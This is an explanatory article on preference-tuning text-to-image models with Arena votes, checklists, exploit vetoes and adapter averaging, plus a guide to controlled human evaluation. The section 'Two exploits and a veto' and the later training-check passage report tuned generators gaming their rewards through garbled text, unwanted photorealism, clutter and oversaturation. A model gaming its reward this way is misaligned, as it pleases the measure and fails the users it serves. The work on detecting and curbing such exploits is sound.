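Before training, a language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt and 182,230 in all. Some questions depend on others, and count as "no" if the answer to the question they depend on is "no". For example, a prompt for a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys has 16 questions. Two of them, whether the skulls are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala, depend on whether there are any skulls. If there are none, all three count as "no", and an otherwise perfect image scores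 13/16, or 0.81. Without this rule, the program that answers the questions might answer "yes" because of some other tiny object. The rule also gives the central parts of a prompt more weight, since an image with no mandala fails eight questions at once.

In the earlier study, a model trained without the dependency rule won 45.8% of AI-judged comparisons against one trained with it. Qwen3.5-27B answered the questions in that study and agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. The Arena experiment used that model's successor. Ban and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody has checked by hand whether the questions cover each prompt properly.

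The earlier recipe, which paired the checklist with PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also did well with people, winning 64.1% of 1,899 votes against six other models. One opponent, a version tuned on ImageReward, raised that average by losing 95.5% of the time. The recipe won 55.9% of votes against the unmodified base model.

### What the prompt leaves out

A checklist of requested things does not penalise a generator for adding others, and it can even reward clutter. One prompt described toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained with the Arena reward and the checklist drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a solid horse is easier to recognise.

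Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist of about 26,000 questions on unwanted content, such as whether the background is plain when the prompt asks for a plain one. They call its score the constraint reward. If it applied to every prompt, it would penalize harmless additions. The prompt "cat in red moccasins", for example, leaves the rest of the scene open, so a garden behind the cat is not a mistake.

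A language model sorted the training prompts into 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open ones. The constraint reward counts only for strict prompts, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". To check the sorting, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts. They agreed with the model on strict versus not strict for 89.5% of them, although a model that never labelled a prompt strict would have agreed on 69.5%. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers labelled strict.

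Restricting the constraint reward to strict prompts raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with the Arena reward and from 0.520 to 0.581 with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as a second AI judge, the restriction produced a large gain with PickScore (0.499 to 0.611) but almost no gain with the Arena reward (0.556 to 0.562). The evidence for the restriction is therefore good, but less consistent than the first judge's results alone would indicate.

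### Two exploits and a veto

The team then audited 205 failures of the best model trained this way and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. For example, when asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, it produced one that looked like a photograph.

They wrote a detector for each exploit. The text detector checks one image at a time. Photorealism is hard to judge from a single image, so the photorealism detector checks whether the tuned model's image looks more photographic than the base model's image for the same prompt. They apply it only to prompts that call for a style other than photography.

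A detector can only take reward away. Let $z_{\text{pref}}$ be an image's preference reward, measured in standard deviations from the batch average, and let $d$ be 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The corrected preference reward is

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - d\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

and the total is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

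where $z_{\text{faith}}$ is the standardised score on the first checklist, $z_{\text{constr}}$ the score on the second, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

In an invented example, the reward model gives 2.8 to an image for the Beskow prompt, which is assumed not to be strict. The batch has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so $z_{\text{pref}} = 1.6$. The image's checklist score is 0.4 standard deviations above average, so its total without a veto is 2.0. If the mean total for this prompt is 0.9 and the batch's spread is 1.1, then $A = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, and training pulls the model towards the image. If the detector flags the image as too photographic, the veto removes the 1.6 and the total falls to 0.4. Ignoring the small change in the group's mean, $A$ is then −0.45 and $r$ is 0.45, so training pushes the model away from the image. If $z_{\text{pref}}$ had been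 −0.8, the veto would have changed nothing.

The veto worked better than adding the detectors' verdicts to the total as another reward. With the Arena reward, the veto reached a win rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 for the added reward. With PickScore, the win rates were 0.571 and 0.419. When the verdicts are added as a reward, the model can earn points just by avoiding garbled text, for instance by drawing something plain.

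That comparison shows how to use a detector, but it does not show that detectors improve the overall result. The recipe without detectors had scored 0.642, so the vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, though they did change what the model was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model trained with vetoes, against 3% without them, and following the prompt accounted for 16%, against 9%. Composition and style accounted for a smaller share of its wins.

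### What each reward added

| Rewards used to tune FLUX.2-dev | Arena reward, Gemini judge | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and first checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Both checklists, the second for strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
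| The same with vetoes | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two adapters | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so neighbouring rows are often too close to tell apart. Adding a checklist to the preference reward makes a clear difference in three of the four columns. The preference reward is just as necessary. When FLUX.2 was trained on the first checklist alone, it won only 36.6% of comparisons because its pictures lost detail.

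Ban and colleagues also tried the combination of public rewards released with DiffusionNFT: PickScore, HPSv2, a CLIP score, GenEval and text recognition. The resulting model won 29.0% of comparisons with unmodified FLUX.2. The training method was the same, so the rewards must have caused the poor result. The same combination had greatly improved the automatic scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a much weaker model.

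Training the reward model on more votes improved the results. The team tested this by repeating the recipe with versions of the reward model saved at several points in its training, using both checklists and no vetoes.

| Vote pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate of the tuned FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| All, about 5.6 million | 0.642 |

Most of the gain comes within the first 100,000 pairs, and later changes are within the margin of error. The first row may understate the gain possible from 10,000 votes, because the reward model processed about 1,000 pairs per update and so had made only about ten updates by that point. Training on the same 10,000 pairs many times might have produced a better reward model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

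Developers can get much of the benefit without access to Arena's votes. The averaged adapter reached 0.615 when trained with PickScore on only 1,000 prompts, which the team planned to release.

### Averaging two adapters

The best FLUX.2 model averages the adapter trained without vetoes and the one trained with them. The first adapter had clear losses on 204 of the 1,000 test prompts and the second on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. The averaged model won 56% of the time on the prompts that only the first adapter had lost, and 40% on those that only the second had lost. Some of that improvement is luck, because prompts selected for a loss tend to go better on any second attempt.

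There are two ways to average adapters, and they give different results. One can average the finished changes to each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \frac12\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_1A_1 + \frac12\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_2A_2$$

Stacking the two pairs of matrices side by side does this exactly but doubles the rank from 64 to 128. Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and then multiplying the averages keeps the rank at 64, but it also multiplies each adapter's $B$ by the other's $A$. In the worst case, these extra products cancel the adapters' changes entirely. For example, if one adapter has $B = A = 1$ and the other has $B = A = -1$, each changes the weight by 1, but the averaged matrices are both 0, so the merged adapter leaves the weight unchanged.

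Ban and colleagues used the exact method for the Arena adapters and the simpler one for the PickScore adapters. In both cases, the average beat the two adapters that went into it. As a control, they averaged two checkpoints from the run with vetoes, which gave 0.644 with the Arena reward and 0.561 with PickScore, lower than the 0.660 and 0.626 from averaging across recipes. So the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards and not just from smoothing one run.

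Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, merge adapters repeatedly instead of once. They train one adapter per reward with Flow-GRPO, average the adapters, fold the average into the base model, and repeat the process from the merged model with new adapters. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
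|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| A separate adapter for each column | 0.93 | 23.36 | 0.93 |
| Those three adapters, averaged once | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Four rounds of training and averaging | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |
| One adapter trained on all three tasks | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |

Averaging the specialists once dilutes each to a third of its strength, which explains the weak results in the third row. Repeating the process recovers most of the loss. The extra rounds in the table also meant extra training, but in a separate test with the total number of steps fixed, ten rounds still beat one by about 12% on GenEval and 11% on text. Joint training did as well on the two rewards that a program can check but gained much less on PickScore.

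Dilution matters less in the Arena recipe because both of its adapters had already trained on preference and both checklists, but *MapReduce LoRA* lets a developer change the balance without retraining. In the third round, raising PickScore's share of the average from a third to 0.8 lifted PickScore from 22.55 to 23.08 and lowered GenEval from 0.88 to 0.83. One risk is that after each merge the KL penalty measures distance from the newly merged model, so nothing limits the total drift from the original. The paper's image results consist of automatic scores and sample pictures, with no human votes, and nobody has compared the two merging methods on the same model.

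### Blind votes

The AI judges favoured the tuned models, but an AI judge, like a reward model, is a proxy for people. Ban and colleagues therefore entered the tuned models in Arena's live comparisons.

| Model | Arena score | Lead over its base | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | – | – |
| Tuned without vetoes | 1190.3 | 57.5 | 58% |
| Average of two adapters | 1202.1 ± 13 | 69.3 | 60% |
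| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | – | – |
| Tuned without vetoes | 1223.5 ± 13 | 19.5 | 53% |

If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the FLUX.2 gain is between about 50 and 88 points, or a win rate of 57% to 62%, so it is real. The Ideogram gain is between about 6 and 33 points, or 51% to 55%, so it is probably real but small. Averaging added 12 points to FLUX.2, which is less than the margin on either score. The better evidence for averaging is that it did better with both judges and both preference rewards.

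Ideogram 4 was harder to improve. Tuning damaged its ability to draw text, its main strength, so every run needed an extra reward for correct lettering. Training on only the Arena preference and this lettering reward cut its win rate to 26.6%, and adding the first checklist raised it only to 40.1%. The full recipe without vetoes reached 55.3%. A narrow reward can harm a strong base model more than a weak one, as Hong and colleagues also found with Janus-Pro.

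### How good the controls are

The voting was blind. For FLUX.2, the team served the base model and the tuned models with the same 50 steps, guidance scale of 4.0 and image size. In the AI-judged tests, both models also received the same kind of expanded prompt, while the judge received the user's original prompt. These controls rule out several of the sampling effects that can be mistaken for a preference gain.

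The base model's score is a little low, though. In December 2025, a Black Forest Labs model, which WaveSpeed's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* identifies as FLUX.2-dev, scored 1149 ± 7 on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), an earlier version of the same leaderboard. In June 2026, Arena (2026) listed what is probably the same model at 1150 ± 5. Measured from that public score, the gain would be 52 points, or a win rate of 57%. The team's own copy is the fairer comparison because it shares the tuned model's settings, and the 17-point difference between that copy and the public entry is barely larger than chance would explain. The Ideogram 4 comparison seems to be with the public entry, so differences in how the two versions were running could account for some of the 19.5 points.

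The AI-judged figures have weaker controls than the live votes. Ban and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and their margins of error cover only the choice of prompts, so another training run could differ by more than those margins. They also chose the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts on which they reported results, which biases the figures upwards. The 205 audited failures probably came from those prompts too, since the model had 204 clear losses there, and if so, the detectors were designed using the test data.

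A fresh set of 791 public prompts avoids both problems, because the team had already chosen the checkpoints before testing on it. The recipe with both checklists won 56.3% of comparisons there, down from 64.2%, and the averaged adapter won 60.1%, down from 66.0%. The preference-only recipe won 52.7%. The recipes ranked in the same order as before. Ban and colleagues suggest that the gains shrank because these prompts are simpler and leave less for the checklists to improve, but part of the drop may come from removing the selection bias.

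All the researchers work for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, or did the work with it. Blind voting makes it hard to tilt the result directly. The more important issue is that the same people can supply the votes for both the reward and the test. Ban and colleagues don't state which preference reward trained the models they entered, but it was almost certainly the Arena reward, because the appendix calls the run with that reward "champ" and labels the images from the live FLUX.2 model "champion (as served)". If so, those models learned from the votes of Arena's visitors on Arena's prompts, and Arena's visitors then judged them.

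This is a fair test of whether tuning can please Arena's users, but a weaker test of whether it can please other people, whose preferences can differ considerably. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a separate site with blind votes, the best untuned version of Ideogram 4 leads FLUX.2-dev by only 11 points, whereas on Arena it led by 54 in June 2026. Since the gap between the same two models differs by more than 40 points across the two sites, a 20-point gain on one may not carry over to the other. The PickScore results are somewhat reassuring because that reward comes from different voters and still produced a win rate of 0.626, but an AI judge decided those wins.

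The team ran FLUX.2 at only one guidance scale, so raising the scale on the base model might produce some of the same gain. Each comparison used one image per model, so the results cannot show whether the tuned model's images have become more alike. A loss of variety is plausible because the KL penalty was very weak, with a weight of 0.0001 for FLUX.2.

Ban and colleagues described their Ideogram model as the best open model on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026. But by 29 November, Arena (2026) had named Qwen-Image-2.1 the best open model in its art category. The leading closed model in that category, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, scored 1,422.

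## A controlled test of one adapter, worked through in numbers

Arena's voters preferred the tuned FLUX.2-dev to its base model, but we can't tell why from their votes alone. A much smaller study can distinguish between the possible explanations if it includes control arms, comparison models that each differ from the tuned one in only one way.

In an invented example, a developer trains an adapter on 5,000 preference pairs with Diffusion-DPO. For each of 400 new prompts, five raters choose between an image made with the adapter and one made without it. Images made with the adapter receive 1,160 of the 2,000 votes, or 58%. This result has at least five possible explanations besides the most natural one, that the adapter learned what raters like.

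| Comparison | Rival explanation | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model against base model, same seeds | Luckier starting noise | Near 50%, there is no gain to explain. Clearly above 50%, the gain is real but its cause is open. |
| Tuned model against base model at its best guidance scale | Tuning only strengthened the prompt's effect | Near 50%, a change of setting would have done the same job. Above 50%, tuning added something else. |
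| Tuned model against an adapter trained on shuffled labels | Any training on these pairs would have helped | Near 50%, the raters' choices added little. Above 50%, the choices mattered. |
| Tuned model against an adapter trained on preferred images only | Copying good images was enough | Near 50%, the rejected images added little. Above 50%, the contrast between the two images helped. |
| Base model against itself, different seeds | Raters favour one side of the screen | The left image should win half the votes. Any clear departure is a habit of the raters. |

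A win rate near 50% means little if the margin of error is wide. A measured win rate of 52% with a margin of 3 points is compatible with both a tie and a true win rate of 55%.

### Starting noise and guidance

The same-seed control takes no extra work, and many studies already use it. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) give a good example of the guidance control in *CANDOR*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that needs no raters and measures how much the prompt helps the model remove noise from its own image. Guidance exaggerates the same effect, so their adapter might have learned only stronger guidance. To check, they ran the base model at five guidance scales, using the same starting noise for every model and scorers not used in training.

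| Model | Guidance scale | Text accuracy | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.5 | 0.577 | 0.280 | 0.83 |
| Base | 7 | 0.626 | 0.283 | 0.91 |
| Base | 9 | 0.643 | 0.283 | 0.93 |
| Base | 11 | 0.644 | 0.280 | 0.90 |
| Base | 13 | 0.644 | 0.275 | 0.84 |
| Tuned | 7 | 0.704 | 0.297 | 1.09 |

The tuned model beats the base model at every scale, even when the base model's best scale is chosen separately for each column. The control still matters because anyone who compared the tuned model only with the base model at 4.5 would have attributed a gain of 0.127 points in text accuracy to tuning, though guidance alone can produce more than half of it. On GenEval, the tuned model led the best base setting by only 0.706 to 0.690. The experiment used one training seed and no human raters.

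Lee and colleagues also kept the training recipe but replaced the reward with one that measures how easily the model denoises its own image, but not what the prompt contributed. The GenEval score fell from the base model's 0.687 to 0.474, so the recipe alone did not cause the gains.

In the invented example, a pilot on other prompts shows that raters like the base model best at a guidance scale of 6. The tuned model wins 55% of votes against the base model at that setting, instead of 58%. Its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 0.32 to 0.20, so guidance seems to account for almost 40% of the gain. With 400 prompts, however, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly all of the gain.

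### The shuffled-label control

For this arm, the developer tosses a coin for each of the 5,000 pairs to decide which image counts as the winner, then trains a second adapter with the same settings. The coin tosses should happen once, before training. If the labels changed on every pass, only the first adapter could memorise its labels.

The shuffled arm is worth running because experiments outside image generation show that language models sometimes improve when they train on random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but the outcomes differed. A shuffled arm run on a different base model therefore can't replace one run on the model being tested.

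Online reinforcement learning has no stored labels to shuffle, but a developer can shuffle the rewards among the images in each prompt's group. The advantages keep the same spread but no longer correspond to the images. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) ran a similar test on a generator of training programs. Shuffling the rewards within a batch made the results much worse, so the generator had been learning from the rewards themselves.

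A search of preprints found no text-to-image study that trained on fully shuffled labels. The closest is *When Preferences Diverge*, which randomly flipped up to 30% of the Pick-a-Pic labels before Diffusion-DPO training. A full shuffle is equivalent to flipping 50%. The table shows mean ImageReward scores.

| Labels flipped | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | −0.15 | 0.51 |
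| 0% | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.66 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score falls by 0.05 points at each of the last two steps. At that pace, a full shuffle would bring it back to −0.15, the base model's score. SDXL would keep a small part of its gain. This suggests that most of the gain from Diffusion-DPO comes from the labels, but it is an extrapolation from a reward model's scores, and people might judge the images differently.

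The loss function points the same way. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the tuned model favours one image of a pair over the other than the base model does. With a coin-toss label, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is lowest at $\Delta=0$. Shuffled training thus tells the model, on average, to leave every pair as a tie. It favours neither image, so it also cannot show how much a model gains from simply copying good pictures.

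### Preferred images only

The preferred-only arm fills that gap with ordinary training on the 5,000 winners. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) included a similar arm for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It used the same seeds for all models and averaged their win rates against the base model across five automatic scorers. Training on winners alone reached 76.75%, compared with 69.38% for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, *When Preferences Diverge* found that Diffusion-DPO did better, with an ImageReward score of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for training on winners alone. Both results match the earlier comparisons of the two methods.

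The rejected images may matter less than their role in the loss suggests. Chen and colleagues, who tuned models on 512 photograph pairs, also applied their method to Pick-a-Pic. They kept the images voters preferred but replaced the rejected ones with machine-made images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned this way scored 7.85 on HPSv3, compared with 6.80 for Diffusion-DPO on the real pairs. The training recipes also differed, so this is only weak evidence.

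Training on winners still uses the raters' choices, because those choices determine which image of each pair is used for training. A sixth arm can measure how much the choices contribute by training on one image picked at random from each pair. If this arm does as well as the one trained on winners, the pool of images was good enough that the raters' choices were unnecessary.

Kang and colleagues also ran a check that needs no new votes. They took 5,000 pairs from outside the training set and counted how often each tuned model's denoising, relative to the base model's, was better on the image the voter preferred than on the other image. The released Diffusion-DPO model scored 48% and the winners-only model 51%, where chance is 50%. Both models had improved their pictures without learning to predict votes by this measure. Their own method, which lets the reference model move during training,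 reached 60%. Random noise in the denoising errors pulls all these figures towards 50%, so the true ability may be somewhat higher.

Suppose the example's adapter wins 57% of votes against the shuffled-label adapter and 52% against the preferred-only one. The raters' choices clearly helped, but most of their value may have come from selecting good images to copy, because 52% is too close to 50% to show that the rejected images added anything.

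### Raters and their habits

If raters tend to favor one side, the tuned model can appear better simply because its images are always on that side. If 16% of votes went to the left image whatever it showed, and the tuned model's image was always on the left, the tuned model would win exactly 58% of votes even if it were no better than the base model. Placing the images at random removes this false gain, but the habit still pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose the left image wins 54% of votes when the base model is compared with itself. About 8% of votes then go left by default, and correcting for them raises the tuned model's win rate from 58% to 58.7%.

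An easier check is to count left and right choices in the main test. *CSFlow* (2026), which trains image generators to match the sensitivity of human vision, did this in its user study and found 48.2% left and 51.8% right. But an average over all pairs can hide a preference for one side that appears only when the images are hard to choose between. Reviewers in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), who compared telescope images, favoured certain positions most strongly when the images were very similar. Comparing two images from the same generator is a stricter test because raters often have little reason to prefer either.

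To measure the raters' consistency, the developer later shows the same people 200 of the pairs again with the sides swapped. If they choose the same image 80% of the time, the random-error formula implies that about 11% of votes are mistakes and that the true win rate is about 60%. Raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

The raters should be people who did not supply the training votes. The prompts should also be new, with no paraphrases of training prompts.

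The wording of the question affects how much raters agree when they rate single images. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) replaced general labels such as "good" with specific ones such as "probably a real photo, but with irregular textures and shapes". Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match.

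### How much 2,000 votes are worth

Five votes on one pair of images carry less information than votes on five different pairs, because a lucky image wins all five raters over at once. Let $N$ be the number of votes, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

| Assumption | Margin on 58% | Equivalent independent votes |
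|---|---|---|
| All votes independent ($\rho=0$) | 2.2 points | 2,000 |
| Votes on a prompt correlate at 0.3 | 3.2 points | 909 |
| Raters of a prompt always agree ($\rho=1$) | 4.8 points | 400 |

The middle row is realistic, since the 63.5% agreement between raters in the first Human Preference Score study corresponds to a correlation of 0.27. When the overall win rate is near 50%, two raters with correlation $\rho$ agree with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$.

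For a fixed number of votes, adding prompts therefore reduces the margin more than adding raters per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and two raters each, the margin would be 2.5 points. Using 2,000 prompts with one rater each would reduce it to 2.2 points, but the developer could no longer measure agreement between raters.

Votes from the same person also tend to be similar. If 40 people cast 50 votes each, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the bracket grows by 49 × 0.05 and the margin rises from 3.2 to 4.7 points. With 200 people casting 10 votes each, the margin would be 3.5 points. *CSFlow* also counts each participant once, so that a few people can't dominate the result. Its images won 65% of votes, and 69% of participants chose them more often than the baseline's.

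*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends margins that allow for such clusters, and paired differences when two models answer the same questions. The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which for these votes could be

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{tuned wins}) = \mu + u_{\text{prompt}} + w_{\text{rater}} + s\cdot\text{side}$$

Here $\mu$ is the general advantage of tuning, $u$ and $w$ vary at random between prompts and between raters, and $s$ accounts for the position habit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares the mixed model with the clustered margin for groups of related test questions. The mixed model assumes that one correlation fits every group, while the clustered margin comes directly from the data. A large difference between their results suggests that the assumption fails.

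The control arms need more votes than the headline result. Suppose the adapter wins 58% against the base model and the shuffled-label adapter wins 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.58\times0.42+0.54\times0.46)}{0.04^2}\approx 2{,}400$$

independent votes. With five raters per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, that becomes about 5,300 votes on 1,060 prompts for each arm.

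Comparing the two adapters directly takes far fewer votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better one should win 54% of the head-to-head votes, and telling 54% from 50% takes about 1,200 independent votes instead of 4,800. Clustering raises this to about 540 prompts with five raters each. The example's 400 prompts are enough to detect a head-to-head win rate of 54.6% or more, so the 52% against the preferred-only adapter was unlikely to be conclusive.

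Otani and colleagues tested sample sizes by drawing random subsets of their prompts 500 times. They needed more than 100 prompts to rank four generators consistently, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend more than 500. An adapter and its base model are usually more alike than four unrelated generators, so using more than 500 prompts is safer.

Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tuned model is truly tied in four independent comparisons, at least one will look significant 19% of the time. The developer can name one main comparison in advance or apply a correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction, clustered margins and sample-size calculations.

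### Checkpoints and training seeds

If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best result lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth. With 1,000 prompts and one verdict each, a standard error is about 1.6 points, so reporting the best checkpoint overstates the result by up to about 1.8 points. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to win and lose on the same prompts, which reduces this bias. If their results correlate at 0.5, the bias is 1.3 points.

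Retesting on fresh prompts, as Ban and colleagues did, removes this bias. The other solution is to choose the checkpoint before training begins. Xu and colleagues compared ToPO with Diffusion-DPO this way, evaluating every run after 500 updates. They trained each method three times, and the paired runs shared a starting point, data order and training settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO had the higher mean on all five automatic scores. On SDXL, it was ahead on three and behind on PickScore and the aesthetic score.

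Repeated training matters because the margin on 58% applies to only one adapter. Suppose three training seeds give 56%, 58% and 60%. The mean is again 58%, but with only three runs its 95% margin is 5 points. Five runs with the same spread would halve that margin. The shuffled-label and preferred-only arms need the same number of runs, since a single control run that scores high by chance could hide a real effect.

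### Checks during training

The developer cannot tell from the win rate at one checkpoint whether the model is still improving or has started to exploit its training signal. In *UniGRPO* (2026), training without regularisation first raised the validation reward and then lowered it, while the pictures took on unnatural, oversaturated textures. The developer should therefore plot several measures against training steps. The figures below are again invented and assume 400 development prompts, separate from those in the final test.

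| Training steps | PickScore win rate | Unrelated judge's win rate | Images with a visible defect | Variety across seeds (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0.60 |
| 250 | 61% | 55% | 18% | 0.59 |
| 500 | 68% | 57% | 17% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 54% | 24% | 0.49 |

A developer who looked only at PickScore would choose the last checkpoint. The other columns support choosing step 500, because after it defects become more common and images for the same prompt grow more alike. The rise in defects from 17% to 24% is just outside the margin of error for 400 images. The developer would then take the adapter from step 500 and use the human votes to test it.

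The second judge must be a different model trained on unrelated data. PickScore, which was trained on similar votes, did not detect the oversaturation that Wang and colleagues saw after training on HPSv2. A general vision-language model is less closely tied to such votes but has its own biases. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen chose the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from a judge without position bias. Its choice changed on 54% of prompts when the order changed. A test that uses such a judge should present every pair in both orders.

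People should count the defects, because language models that can read images agree less closely with human ratings on defects than on whether the requested objects are present. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared ratings by people and by such models. The best general model, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.50 with people on whether the requested objects were present, but only 0.35 on artifacts and 0.40 on anatomy.

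File size is a crude but easy extra check, since plain images compress well. When Lee and colleagues trained on the reward that lowered the GenEval score, the average file size of images for that benchmark fell from 334 to 213 kibibytes as the pictures became simpler.
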